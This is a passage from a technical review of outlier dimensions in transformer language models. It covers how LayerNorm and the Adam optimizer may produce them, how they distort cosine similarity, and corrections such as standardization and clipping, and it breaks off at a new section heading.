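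BERT does much better at low precision without LayerNorm's scaling factor. Wei and colleagues compared exact and 6-bit vectors after BERT's attention sublayers. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from 93.3 to 98.6 percent across the layers with the ordinary LayerNorm, and was at least 98.7 percent without the scaling factor. Their 6-bit BERT averaged 81.2 on GLUE, compared with 83.8 at full precision and 74.5 for the best earlier method they tested.

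Those BERT scores also benefit from a second technique, which clips extreme values. Wei and colleagues tested the change to the scaling factor alone on RoBERTa, where it raised 6-bit accuracy on MNLI from 34.9 to 53.5 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for the full-precision model. So the scaling factor accounts for only part of the problem, and it can only amplify values that are already there. Wei and colleagues suspect that uneven token frequencies in pre-training make the outliers sharpest at tokens such as the separator and the comma.

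The BERT-base parameters that Kovaleva and colleagues published show that LayerNorm's scaling factor doesn't amplify every outlier dimension. In the final LayerNorm of layer 11, removing dimension 308's factor of 1.67 shrinks its constant shift from −0.67 to −0.40, while removing dimension 381's factor of 0.185 raises its shift from 1.23 to 6.67. The small factor compresses dimension 381, and the bias supplies its offset. This doesn't contradict the similarity scores of Wei and colleagues, which come from the other LayerNorm in each layer.

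### Why no dimension should stand out

Even if LayerNorm enlarges dimension 308, it is unclear why a single dimension should be extreme in the first place. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) start from an argument that this shouldn't happen. Each sublayer reads the hidden vector through a weight matrix that mixes all the dimensions and writes its result back through another, so neither step singles out dimension 308.

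Suppose that a sublayer reads $W_{\text{in}}h$ from the hidden vector $h$, computes some result $z$ and adds $W_{\text{out}}z$. Take any rotation matrix $R$, for which $R^\top R$ is the identity. Now replace $h$ with $Rh$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$:

$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rh)=W_{\text{in}}h,\qquad Rh+(RW_{\text{out}})z=R\,(h+W_{\text{out}}z)$$

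The sublayer receives the same numbers as before, and the new hidden vector is the old one rotated. If the embeddings and the output matrix change to match, the model makes identical predictions with different values in its dimensions. Concentrating a large component in one dimension therefore does not lower the loss. A component in a random direction contributes about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length to each of the $d$ dimensions. In BERT-base, a component of length 27.7 would add about 1 to each of the 768 dimensions, so none would look extreme.

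LayerNorm is the exception within the model. Dividing a vector by its overall size works the same way after a rotation, but subtracting the mean and scaling each dimension by its own factor do not.

### How Adam breaks the symmetry

The other exception lies in training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters directly against the gradient, so if the coordinates rotate, the step rotates with them. Adam instead keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient's square:

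$$m_t=\rho_1m_{t-1}+(1-\rho_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\rho_2v_{t-1}+(1-\rho_2)g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are usually 0.9 and 0.999, the hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant.

Suppose that two parameters have the constant gradient (4, 3). Adam divides each entry by its own typical size, so it takes the step (−η, −η). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along the first axis, it becomes (5, 0). Adam's step is then (−η, 0), which is (−0.8η, −0.6η) in the original coordinates. Changing the axes has therefore changed the direction in which Adam moves. SGD would take the step (−4η, −3η), measured in the original coordinates, with either set of axes.

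Adam's division also lets small but steady gradients produce large changes over time. A parameter whose gradient is always 0.001 moves as fast as one whose gradient is always 1. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a LayerNorm bias could drift by 1 over 10,000 steps, and the bias of dimension 381 in layer 11 is close to 1. With the same learning rate and a gradient of 0.001, SGD would move it by 0.001 over the same number of steps.

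This explains why the choice of coordinates affects Adam's updates, but not why only one or two dimensions grow much larger than the rest. In the first example, Adam even made the steps of the two parameters more equal. Elhage and colleagues don't derive why so few dimensions grow this way, so the argument depends on experiments.

### Training in rotated coordinates

Elhage and colleagues studied a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. To avoid depending on one threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations of a vector's entries from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Normally distributed entries give a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme entries raise it sharply. For example, a vector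 with 767 entries near ±1 and a single entry of 20 has a kurtosis of about 91.

The model's hidden vectors had a kurtosis far above 3. Randomly rotating them reduced it to almost exactly 3, as expected from the symmetry argument, so the extreme values were aligned with individual dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and uses one scaling factor for all dimensions. This model performed just as well, and its outliers were as strong or slightly stronger. They also considered rounding errors, which depend on the coordinates a computer uses to store numbers. But rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, so the model did not rely on its original coordinates.

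Their most informative experiment inserted fixed random rotations between the hidden vectors and the layers' weights during training. One model used the same rotation everywhere. Its hidden vectors had no outliers, but after the researchers rotated the vectors back into the coordinates of the weights, the outliers were as strong as in the original model. A second model used a different rotation at each point where a layer read or wrote the hidden vectors, and only faint traces of outliers remained. Both models learned as well as the original.

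The extreme values line up with the coordinates in which the layers store their weights and Adam keeps its averages. Strong outliers also seem to require many layers to share the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only tentatively, because they had reached that explanation by elimination and hadn't trained a model with any other optimizer. Their rotated models also show that a transformer can do without outlier dimensions if it learns without them from the start, even though removing them from a trained BERT badly damages it.

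### Replacing Adam

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 on web text with different optimizers, using one scaling factor for all dimensions. The average kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 3.2 with SGD, and 5.0 with SGD plus momentum, which averages recent gradients.

A model might lack outliers simply because it learned badly, as in the RoBERTa that Luo and colleagues trained without position embeddings. This objection applies to plain SGD, which reached a worse perplexity than Adam (33.4 compared with 26.6), but not to SGD with momentum, which reached 25.3 after training eight times as long. A language model with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, shows the same contrast at equal loss. Its kurtosis rises more than 100 above the normal value with Adam but stays at about 3 with SGD and momentum,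 although SGD needs roughly 16 times as many steps.

Because SGD is so slow, Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation $Q$, computes Adam's averages and step from the result, and rotates the step back before changing the parameters:

$$\bar{g}_t=Qg_t,\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,Q^\top\frac{\hat{m}_t(\bar{g})}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t(\bar{g})}+\epsilon}$$

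The kurtosis fell to 3.0, and the perplexity was 26.8, almost the same as with Adam. This is direct evidence that the coordinates in which Adam works help cause the outliers.

The models in this comparison also had a modified attention function. Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to often gives its weight to the first token. The modified function, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator, which allows all the weights to be small. Kaul and colleagues tested the two changes separately in longer training runs:

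| Model (130 million parameters) | Change | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 | softmax-1 | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 | Both | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 | None | 17.4 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2 | softmax-1 | 17.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
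| Llama 2 | Both | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers at ordinary tokens but few of those at the first token. Kaul and colleagues concluded that outliers and excessive attention to the first token are unrelated problems with separate solutions. Their Llama results don't fit that conclusion, because OrthoAdam made no difference by itself but removed the outliers at all tokens once the researchers also changed the attention function. Adam therefore can't fully explain the outliers, even at ordinary tokens.

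Kaul and colleagues also ran a test that the position view had lacked. They trained a GPT-2 without position encoding, using ordinary LayerNorm and Adam. Its perplexity was 27.4, compared with 26.9 for the same model with position embeddings, so it had learned its task almost as well. Its kurtosis was 283, compared with 264. A next-word model can therefore develop outliers without a learned position table. However, a model without that table can still infer positions from its attention pattern, and these kurtosis figures don't separate the first token from the rest.

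### What LayerNorm contributes

Elhage and colleagues ruled out LayerNorm as the cause of rogue dimensions, while Wei and colleagues said its scaling factor amplifies them. Results from Kaul and colleagues help explain how both could be right. The table gives the kurtosis of GPT-2 models that all use softmax-1. RMSNorm is a simpler version of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean.

| Normalization | Adam | OrthoAdam |
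|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 244.7 | 188.4 |
| RMSNorm, one scaling factor per dimension | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| RMSNorm, a single scaling factor | 140.0 | 3.0 |

With Adam, outliers form whether or not each dimension has its own scaling factor, which agrees with Elhage and colleagues' result. OrthoAdam removes them only if the dimensions share a single factor. In these models, either Adam or separate scaling factors can be enough to produce outliers. Kaul and colleagues name adaptive optimizers such as Adam as the primary cause, but OrthoAdam, their solution, doesn't remove the outliers with ordinary LayerNorm, which scales each dimension separately.

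In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found that their next-word models developed outliers with LayerNorm, with RMSNorm, and even with a normalization that has no learned parameters and only rescales each vector to a fixed length. Outliers also formed whether normalization came before each sublayer, as in GPT-2, or after it, as in BERT.

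He and colleagues then built a transformer without the usual normalization layers. To keep training stable, they scaled down each sublayer's output and added a mechanism that stops attention from concentrating on single tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, this model matched a standard transformer's perplexity of 13.9. Its kurtosis rose only to about 20, while one layer of the standard model went above 1,000. So normalization seems to promote outliers even apart from its learned parameters. Elhage and colleagues could not have seen this effect, because their replacement for LayerNorm still rescaled every vector.

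However, the new design also scales down the sublayers' outputs. He and colleagues found that this scaling reduces outliers even in a model that keeps LayerNorm, so removing normalization can't account for the whole reduction.

They also varied the optimizer. SOAP, like OrthoAdam, runs Adam in rotated coordinates, but derives the rotation from the gradients during training. AdamW is a common variant of Adam. The following figures are for 125-million-parameter models trained on books and Wikipedia with the same maximum learning rate.

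| Architecture | Kurtosis with AdamW | Kurtosis with SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm before each sublayer | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| No standard normalization | 12.0 | 1.2 |

He and colleagues found that changing either the architecture or the optimizer greatly reduced the outliers, and changing both nearly removed them. They suggest that extreme outliers result from an interaction between the two. Switching to the SOAP optimizer also lowered the perplexity of the LayerNorm model from 15.4 to 14.8, so reducing the outliers did not worsen performance. He and colleagues compute kurtosis from each dimension's typical size over many tokens. This measure has a minimum of 1, so its values aren't comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.

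Making Adam less adaptive has a similar but less reliable effect. The constant $\epsilon$ in its update limits how much it can magnify small gradients. For a gradient that is always $10^{-6}$, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduces the step from 0.99η to 0.09η. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this change lowered the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but slowed learning considerably. In the smaller LayerNorm model, it lowered the kurtosis only from 61.4 to 43.6.

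SOAP nearly eliminated outliers in a model with ordinary LayerNorm, but OrthoAdam left a kurtosis of 188. The difference could come from how the two optimizers choose their rotations, how the studies measured kurtosis, or other details of the models. Neither study includes an experiment that distinguishes these explanations.

How far the results apply to BERT, which normalizes after each sublayer, is also uncertain. Kaul and colleagues used models that normalize before each sublayer, and Elhage and colleagues don't state where theirs normalize. He and colleagues tested BERT's arrangement, but they trained the models on next-word prediction and used only AdamW in that comparison. When normalization comes before each sublayer, as in GPT-2, the next weights can completely absorb the scaling factors. In BERT, the factors also multiply the main vector, which is why Wei and colleagues needed an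 extra multiplication on the residual connection. BERT's LayerNorm therefore breaks the rotation symmetry more directly and may matter more than in the models Elhage and colleagues tested.

### From a shared direction to a single dimension

An identity that He and colleagues derive connects outlier dimensions with anisotropy. Take the vectors of $n$ tokens, with $d$ dimensions each, and scale them so that the average squared entry is 1. Let $K$ be the kurtosis as He and colleagues define it, which runs from 1, when all dimensions are equally large, to $d$, when one dimension holds everything. Then

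$$\sum_{a,b}(x_a\cdot x_b)^2=n^2d\,K+\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sum_a x_{a,i}\,x_{a,j}\Big)^2$$

The left side adds up the squared products of all pairs of tokens, so it is large when the vectors are similar. The last term measures how strongly different dimensions vary together. If the tokens are very similar, either $K$ or the last term must be large.

Suppose two tokens have the same vector, (√2, 0). The left side is 16. Only the first dimension is nonzero, so $K$ is 2, the first term on the right is also 16 and the last term is 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees, to (1, 1), leaves the left side at 16 but lowers $K$ to 1, and the two terms on the right become 8 each. The tokens are just as similar as before, but there is no outlier dimension.

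Similarity between tokens thus makes outliers possible, but something that depends on the coordinates has to concentrate that similarity in a single dimension. The experiments with rotated optimizers suggest that Adam does this, and that separate scaling factors also do in some models. In the standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer whose kurtosis exceeded 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, and their average similarity peaked above 0.8 at about the same time as the kurtosis. He and colleagues stress that the argument isn't a proof, because the last term could grow instead of $K$, and they found that the link depends on the type of optimizer.

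This account also explains why an outlier's index is arbitrary. Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, but it applies the same rule to every axis and to positive and negative gradients. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that copies of BERT-base from Google and from Hugging Face have outliers in different positions and with opposite signs, as one would expect if the dimension that grows is random. Outliers in models of images or program code also fit this account, because Adam is not specific to language. The protein and audio models in which Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers are harder to explain, because such models normally use normalization and adaptive optimizers too.

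The optimizer cannot explain which properties of the text affect the outliers' values. Adam works only with gradients, which depend on the text and the task. It keeps separate running averages for each parameter, which may explain why a large component ends up on dimension 381, but not why its value correlates with token frequency in BERT's middle layers.

Kaul and colleagues go further and suggest that outlier dimensions are artefacts that correspond to nothing meaningful in the input, since the same ones are extreme for every text. That doesn't follow, because a dimension can be extreme for all tokens due to its mean and still carry information in how it varies around that mean. To test the suggestion, one could train a BERT with SOAP instead of Adam and find the direction that its hidden vectors share. If their positions along that direction still correlated with token frequency, the frequency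 signal would exist without an outlier dimension, and Adam would have determined only where BERT stores it.

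## The view that they hide linguistic information from similarity measures

Outlier dimensions distort cosine similarity, the measure researchers most often use to compare hidden vectors. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel argued that one to five rogue dimensions can dominate this measure and hide what the rest of the vector contains. After simple rescaling, similarities computed from the late layers of four models matched human ratings of word similarity about as well as those from the middle layers. The evidence for this distortion is strong, and studies of newer models have found it again. Timkey and van Schijndel also claimed that rogue dimensions themselves hold little linguistic information beyond position and punctuation, but the evidence for this is weaker.

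### Why late layers seemed to lose word meaning

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh found that any two of GPT-2's last-layer vectors point in nearly the same direction, even though GPT-2 predicts words well from them. Ethayarajh also measured self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences, and subtracted the average for random pairs of words. The difference fell in higher layers and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer, so by this measure two uses of "dog" were hardly more alike than "dog" and a random word. Ethayarajh concluded that the higher layers make each vector highly specific to its context.

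Late layers also did worse on word-similarity tests. When Ethayarajh reduced each word's vectors to a single vector, BERT's score on SimLex-999 fell from 0.32 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last, and GPT-2's fell from 0.17 to 0.14. Other researchers had found little or no correlation between human similarity ratings and vector similarity in the final layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet.

A single outlier dimension can produce both effects. Take two vectors with 767 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, plus one coordinate that is 50 in both. The ordinary coordinates add about 767 to each squared length, but their products roughly cancel out, so

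$$\cos\approx\frac{50^2}{767+50^2}=\frac{2500}{3267}\approx 0.77$$

Random pairs of vectors have only the outlier in common, which gives them a cosine similarity of about 0.77. Suppose that two uses of the same word have a cosine similarity of 0.6 in their ordinary coordinates. Including the outlier raises it to (2500 + 0.6 × 767)/3267, or about 0.91. Subtracting the 0.77 for random pairs leaves a self-similarity of 0.14 instead of 0.6. The other 767 coordinates still identify the word just as clearly, but they have little effect on the cosine similarity.

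### One dimension's share of the similarity

To find the dimensions responsible, Timkey and van Schijndel computed each dimension's share of the average cosine similarity of random token pairs. In the example above, the coordinate of 50 has a share of nearly 1, because the products of the other coordinates average out to zero.

A dimension could raise every cosine without affecting which pairs look most alike. They therefore removed the dimension with the largest share, recomputed the cosines, and squared the correlation between the old and new values. This gives the proportion of variance in the original cosines that the remaining dimensions explain. For comparison, they included word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

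| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of the largest dimension | Variance explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 96.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 21.3% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 2.8% |
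| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 98.7% |

In BERT's layer 11, removing one rogue dimension out of 768 leaves similarity scores almost unrelated to the original ones. The problem starts as early as layer 2, where the scores computed without one dimension explain only 58 percent of the variance in the originals. GPT-2 seems more robust only because three dimensions together dominate its scores. Removing all three leaves 35 percent of the variance explained in layer 11 and 23 percent in layer 12. However, the published figures for removing three and five dimensions are identical in every layer of every transformer, so one set is probably a mistake.

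A low percentage doesn't prove that the removed dimension varies much from token to token. Timkey and van Schijndel reasoned that a constant dimension would add a constant to every cosine, but this is true only if all vectors are about equally long. Suppose the outlier is always 50, and the other coordinates have a squared length of 400 for some tokens and 1,200 for others. Two unrelated tokens of the first kind have a cosine of 2500/2900, or 0.86, and two of the second kind have a cosine of 2500/3700, or 0.68. Cosine similarity then reflects the vectors' lengths, even though the outlier never changes.

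Their results for Euclidean distance suggest that something like this happens in BERT's last layer. A dimension with an extreme mean or an extreme variance makes cosine similarity misleading, but a constant dimension has no effect on Euclidean distance, because it cancels out in the subtraction. Without the highest-variance dimension, the remaining dimensions still explained 99 percent of the variation in distance in layer 12, compared with 43 percent in layer 11. So the outlier in BERT's last layer may have an extreme mean without an extreme variance, which would fit the low variance that Luo and colleagues reported.

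### First positions and full stops

To find out what the rogue dimensions respond to, Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of each layer's highest-variance dimension for 10,000 Wikipedia tokens. In many layers, either the full stops or the tokens at position 0 formed a peak separate from the other tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens at position 0 had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. In RoBERTa, the average was above 0.99 at position 0 and 0.56 elsewhere.

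RoBERTa's result is unsurprising, because the first token is normally the same start marker in every text. GPT-2 normally has no such marker, so different words appear at position 0, yet their vectors still point in almost the same direction. The position itself therefore seems to matter, at least in GPT-2, which gives some support to Luo and colleagues' explanation based on position embeddings.

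Timkey and van Schijndel concluded from these plots that rogue dimensions handle only a small part of a model's linguistic abilities, such as punctuation and position. But they separated only those two groups of tokens. Colouring the tokens by part of speech might have revealed other patterns, and a probe trained on the rogue dimensions alone would have been a better test. The full stop is also among the most common tokens, so its separate peak could equally reflect its frequency.

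### Removing a dimension from one layer

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity matter most for the model's predictions. They set one dimension to zero in one layer at a time, for each of the last four layers, and compared the predictions before and after. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over 10,000 predictions:

$$D=\sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{P_i(w)}$$

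Here $P(w)$ is the probability that the intact model gives word $w$, and $P_i(w)$ is the probability with dimension $i$ set to zero. If the predictions don't change, $D$ is 0.

In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions hardly changed the predictions. This could happen if those dimensions add about the same amount to every word's score. For example, if a dimension has the value 180, as XLNet's dimension 667 does on average, and its output weight is 0.01 for every word, it adds 1.8 to every score. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so removing the dimension would not change them. Timkey and van Schijndel did not examine the output weights, so this is only a possible explanation.

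They found that removing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary one. The contrast between a rogue dimension's effect on predictions and its effect on cosine similarity looks especially sharp because they compared relative influence. With 768 dimensions, the average one has 0.13 percent of the total influence on predictions. A dimension with ten times that influence would still have only 1.3 percent, which looks negligible beside a 97 percent share of cosine similarity.

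The mismatch was also milder in BERT's last layer, so the argument is weakest for the model in which researchers first debated these dimensions. Removing a dimension from one late layer leaves it intact in the earlier ones, so the result is compatible with the severe damage Kovaleva and colleagues found when they zeroed BERT's outliers in all twelve layers.

### Standardization and its rivals

The simplest remedy that Timkey and van Schijndel tried was standardization, which gives every dimension mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over a sample of text:

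$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose the outlier in the earlier example has mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Two unrelated tokens with an outlier value of 60 have a cosine similarity of about 0.82, and two with a value of 40 have about 0.68. The other 767 coordinates typically shift these figures by only about 0.01. Subtracting the mean turns the values into 10 and −10. The outlier now adds or subtracts about 0.12 from the cosine, while the other coordinates together typically contribute about 0.03, so the outlier still dominates. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the values into 1 and −1, and the outlier contributes no more than any other dimension.

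They compared standardization with three alternatives. The first only subtracts the mean. The second, called all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and then removes the seven principal components with the most variance, which are the directions along which the vectors differ most. The third, Spearman correlation, replaces each vector's values with their ranks from 1 to 768, so an extreme value such as 50 counts only as the largest, however far it is from the rest.

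They tested the corrections on 4,577 word pairs from four collections of human similarity ratings. They averaged each word's vectors from 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, then correlated the similarity between the two averaged vectors in each pair with the human ratings.

| Correction | Effect on agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Standardization | Better in all layers except BERT's early ones |
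| Subtracting the mean | Better in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| All-but-the-top | Generally better, but still poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
| Ranks | Better in every layer of every model, but often by less than standardization or all-but-the-top |

Subtracting the mean fails in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because their rogue dimensions vary too much. How well all-but-the-top works depends on how many components it removes. Removing one worked better in RoBERTa, but no number helped much in GPT-2's last layer.

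After standardization, the late layers matched the ratings at least as well as the middle layers did, so the earlier decline came largely from the similarity measure. The same holds for self-similarity, which was consistently high in every layer of all four models after Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions with the largest shares.

Standardization rescales all 768 dimensions, though, not just the outliers, so it also gives more weight to ordinary dimensions with a small variance. Some of the improvement could come from those.

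### Clipping only the outliers

Luo and colleagues ran a more specific test using clipping, which sets only the outliers to zero in finished vectors. After clipping, the average cosine similarity between random tokens was close to zero in BERT and RoBERTa.

They first tested clipping on WiC, a set of sentence pairs that share a word, used in either the same sense or different ones. If the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors exceeded a threshold, they counted the pair as having the same sense. For the other tests, they averaged each sentence's token vectors and correlated the cosine similarity of sentence pairs with human ratings. The table gives the results before and after clipping, for the best layer in each case. WiC figures are percentages of correct answers, and the rest are correlations multiplied by 100.

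| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | Averaged GloVe vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 67.5 / 68.4 | 69.0 / 69.9 | |
| STS-B | 58.6 / 63.1 | 56.6 / 60.6 | 58.0 |
| SICK-R | 60.8 / 61.7 | 64.7 / 64.8 | 53.8 |
| STS 2012 | 48.0 / 50.4 | 40.0 / 43.4 | 55.1 |
| STS 2013 | 61.2 / 61.4 | 58.3 / 59.7 | 70.7 |
| STS 2014 | 50.1 / 54.5 | 49.8 / 51.9 | 59.7 |
| STS 2015 | 61.2 / 67.0 | 64.4 / 66.2 | 68.3 |
| STS 2016 | 62.4 / 64.2 | 64.8 / 67.1 | 63.7 |

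Every score improved, but the WiC gain is weak evidence. It amounts to about 50 of 5,428 pairs, and the researchers tried only nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9. When outliers push most similarities close to 1, steps of 0.1 are too coarse to separate the pairs well, so finer steps might have given the unclipped vectors the same score. The sentence tests use no threshold, so this problem doesn't affect them, and several of their gains are much larger.

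Clipping also had a mixed effect on which layer worked best. On WiC, BERT's best layer moved from 7 to 10, as expected if outliers had been hiding information in later layers. On the sentence tests, the last layer had been best on three of them before clipping, but afterwards the best layer was always the first or second. So outliers can't be the only reason BERT's late layers do poorly at comparing sentences.

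Clipped BERT and RoBERTa vectors still did worse than averaged GloVe vectors on the tests from 2012 to 2015. Luo and colleagues say in their text that this was also true for 2016, but their table shows both models beating GloVe that year. They concluded that anisotropy only partly explains the poor performance of BERT's averaged vectors.

### What word ratings leave out

Agreement with word ratings shows that the vectors contain information about word meaning, but it doesn't measure syntax or how a word's meaning changes with its context. Timkey and van Schijndel average each word's vectors to remove most of the effect of context, which can also bring out information that is weak in any single vector. If the effect of context is random, averaging 400 vectors makes it 20 times smaller and leaves the part that comes from the word itself unchanged.

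This may explain an apparent conflict with later probing results. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained linear probes on single-token vectors from 25 models to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Accuracy in English started between 80 and 100 percent and fell in deeper layers, most in BERT and similar models. Probes for inflection, such as past tense or plural, stayed at around 90 to 100 percent in all layers. Late layers may therefore make a word's identity harder to read from a single vector, even if it's still clear in an average of hundreds of vectors.

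The drop may have other causes, because there are far more dictionary forms than inflections and most of the errors involved rare words. Still, the drop means standardized similarity alone can't show that late layers preserve everything.

Factors other than rogue dimensions also distort cosine similarity. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) compared cosine similarity with human ratings of words in context and found that the errors depended on how widely a word's vectors are spread, which is related to the word's frequency. For words with a narrow spread, cosine similarity tended to be higher than the human rating.

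### Is anisotropy a defect?

Timkey and van Schijndel described anisotropy as essentially an artefact of a few dimensions. After they removed five dimensions from each model, the average cosine similarity between random pairs was at most 0.25 in every layer. This was a large reduction, but some anisotropy remained. Luo and colleagues also found some anisotropy left after clipping.

Vectors can also be anisotropic without any outlier dimension. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) points out that a few dominant directions, each spread over many dimensions, have the same effect. The study also found outliers in multilingual BERT, where Rajaee and Pilehvar had found none, and confirmed that certain outliers make it harder to match sentences across languages.

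Researchers also disagree about how to measure anisotropy. *IsoScore* (2021) criticizes the average cosine similarity of random pairs, because subtracting the mean vector from all vectors brings this measure to about zero, however unevenly the vectors are spread. The means of individual dimensions can be large, ranging from about −32 to 198 in GPT-2.

Even a reliable measure of anisotropy would not settle whether it is harmful. Earlier work treated it as a flaw because it interferes with similarity comparisons. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* summarizes the arguments against this view. Useful vectors often form clusters, and clustered vectors can't be spread evenly in all directions. Some models improve when fine-tuning makes them more anisotropic, and using fewer directions may help a model generalize. These arguments are compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's practical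 advice, because a model can work well even when cosine similarity is a poor way to compare its vectors.

### Newer models

Outliers still distort similarity in many current models, but the extent varies widely. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared sentence vectors from 19 models on seven sets of sentence pairs. The models included general language models and embedding models, which developers fine-tune for comparing texts.

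| Model | Type | Largest dimension's share of the variance | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | General | 41.1% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 15.0% | 0.572 |
| RoBERTa-base | General | 8.4% | 0.954 |
| Mistral-7B | General | 3.2% | 0.466 |
| BERT-base | General | 1.5% | 0.549 |
| E5-large | Embedding | 0.2% | 0.696 |
| BGE-large | Embedding | 0.2% | 0.308 |

In nine models, the largest dimension accounted for more than 1 percent of the variance. Comparing these models' vectors by rank instead of cosine similarity raised the correlation with the correct answers by an average of 0.053. No alternative to cosine similarity helped noticeably on the other ten models, nearly all of which were embedding models. The average cosine of random pairs was a poorer predictor of whether an alternative would help. E5-large has a higher average than Qwen2.5-7B, but its variance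 is well spread across dimensions, and cosine similarity works well on it.

Parupudi then removed the ten principal components with the most variance. In the nine affected models, the average correlation for cosine similarity rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the other measures shrank by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10 percent. The well-spread models averaged 0.602 with no correction, so removing the dominant directions closed only about a third of the gap. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the embedding models were trained for this task.

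Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, show how the distortion can change a study's conclusions. They examined measures of how much a model shares representations across languages. Random vectors had an average cosine of 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, a mainly English model. In the layer they examined for Qwen3, two principal components held 98 percent of the variance, whereas in OPT it took 3,477. So a cosine near 1 can come from a shared mean alone, or from a shared mean plus a few directions that contain nearly all the variation.

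One of the first measures they tested reduces the vectors to the components that account for 98 percent of the variance. It gave the multilingual model XGLM-4.5B the same near-zero score as OPT, although XGLM was much better at applying what it had learned in English to other languages. A measure based on each token's nearest neighbours in the full space predicted this ability far better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 21 models.

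Similarity also varies across models and layers. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), vectors from different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 in Pythia. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the similarity of random words in Llama models jumps at the second layer and then falls, so it isn't always highest in the last layers. Outlier size also varies by model. Li and Subramani measured values of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

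Some researchers now correct for the problem routinely. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) subtract the mean before every comparison. They found dimensions more than 15 times the typical size in all five models they checked, from 10 of GPT-2's 768 to 53 of Qwen-3-14B's 5,120. Their method predicts each token's average vector layer by layer. When they fixed the rogue dimensions at their true averages, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors in the last layer rose from 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and from 0.72 to 0.82 in Qwen-3-14B. The similarity fell slightly in two Llama models because most of their error came from other dimensions.

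## Does damage after removal show that a dimension carries information?

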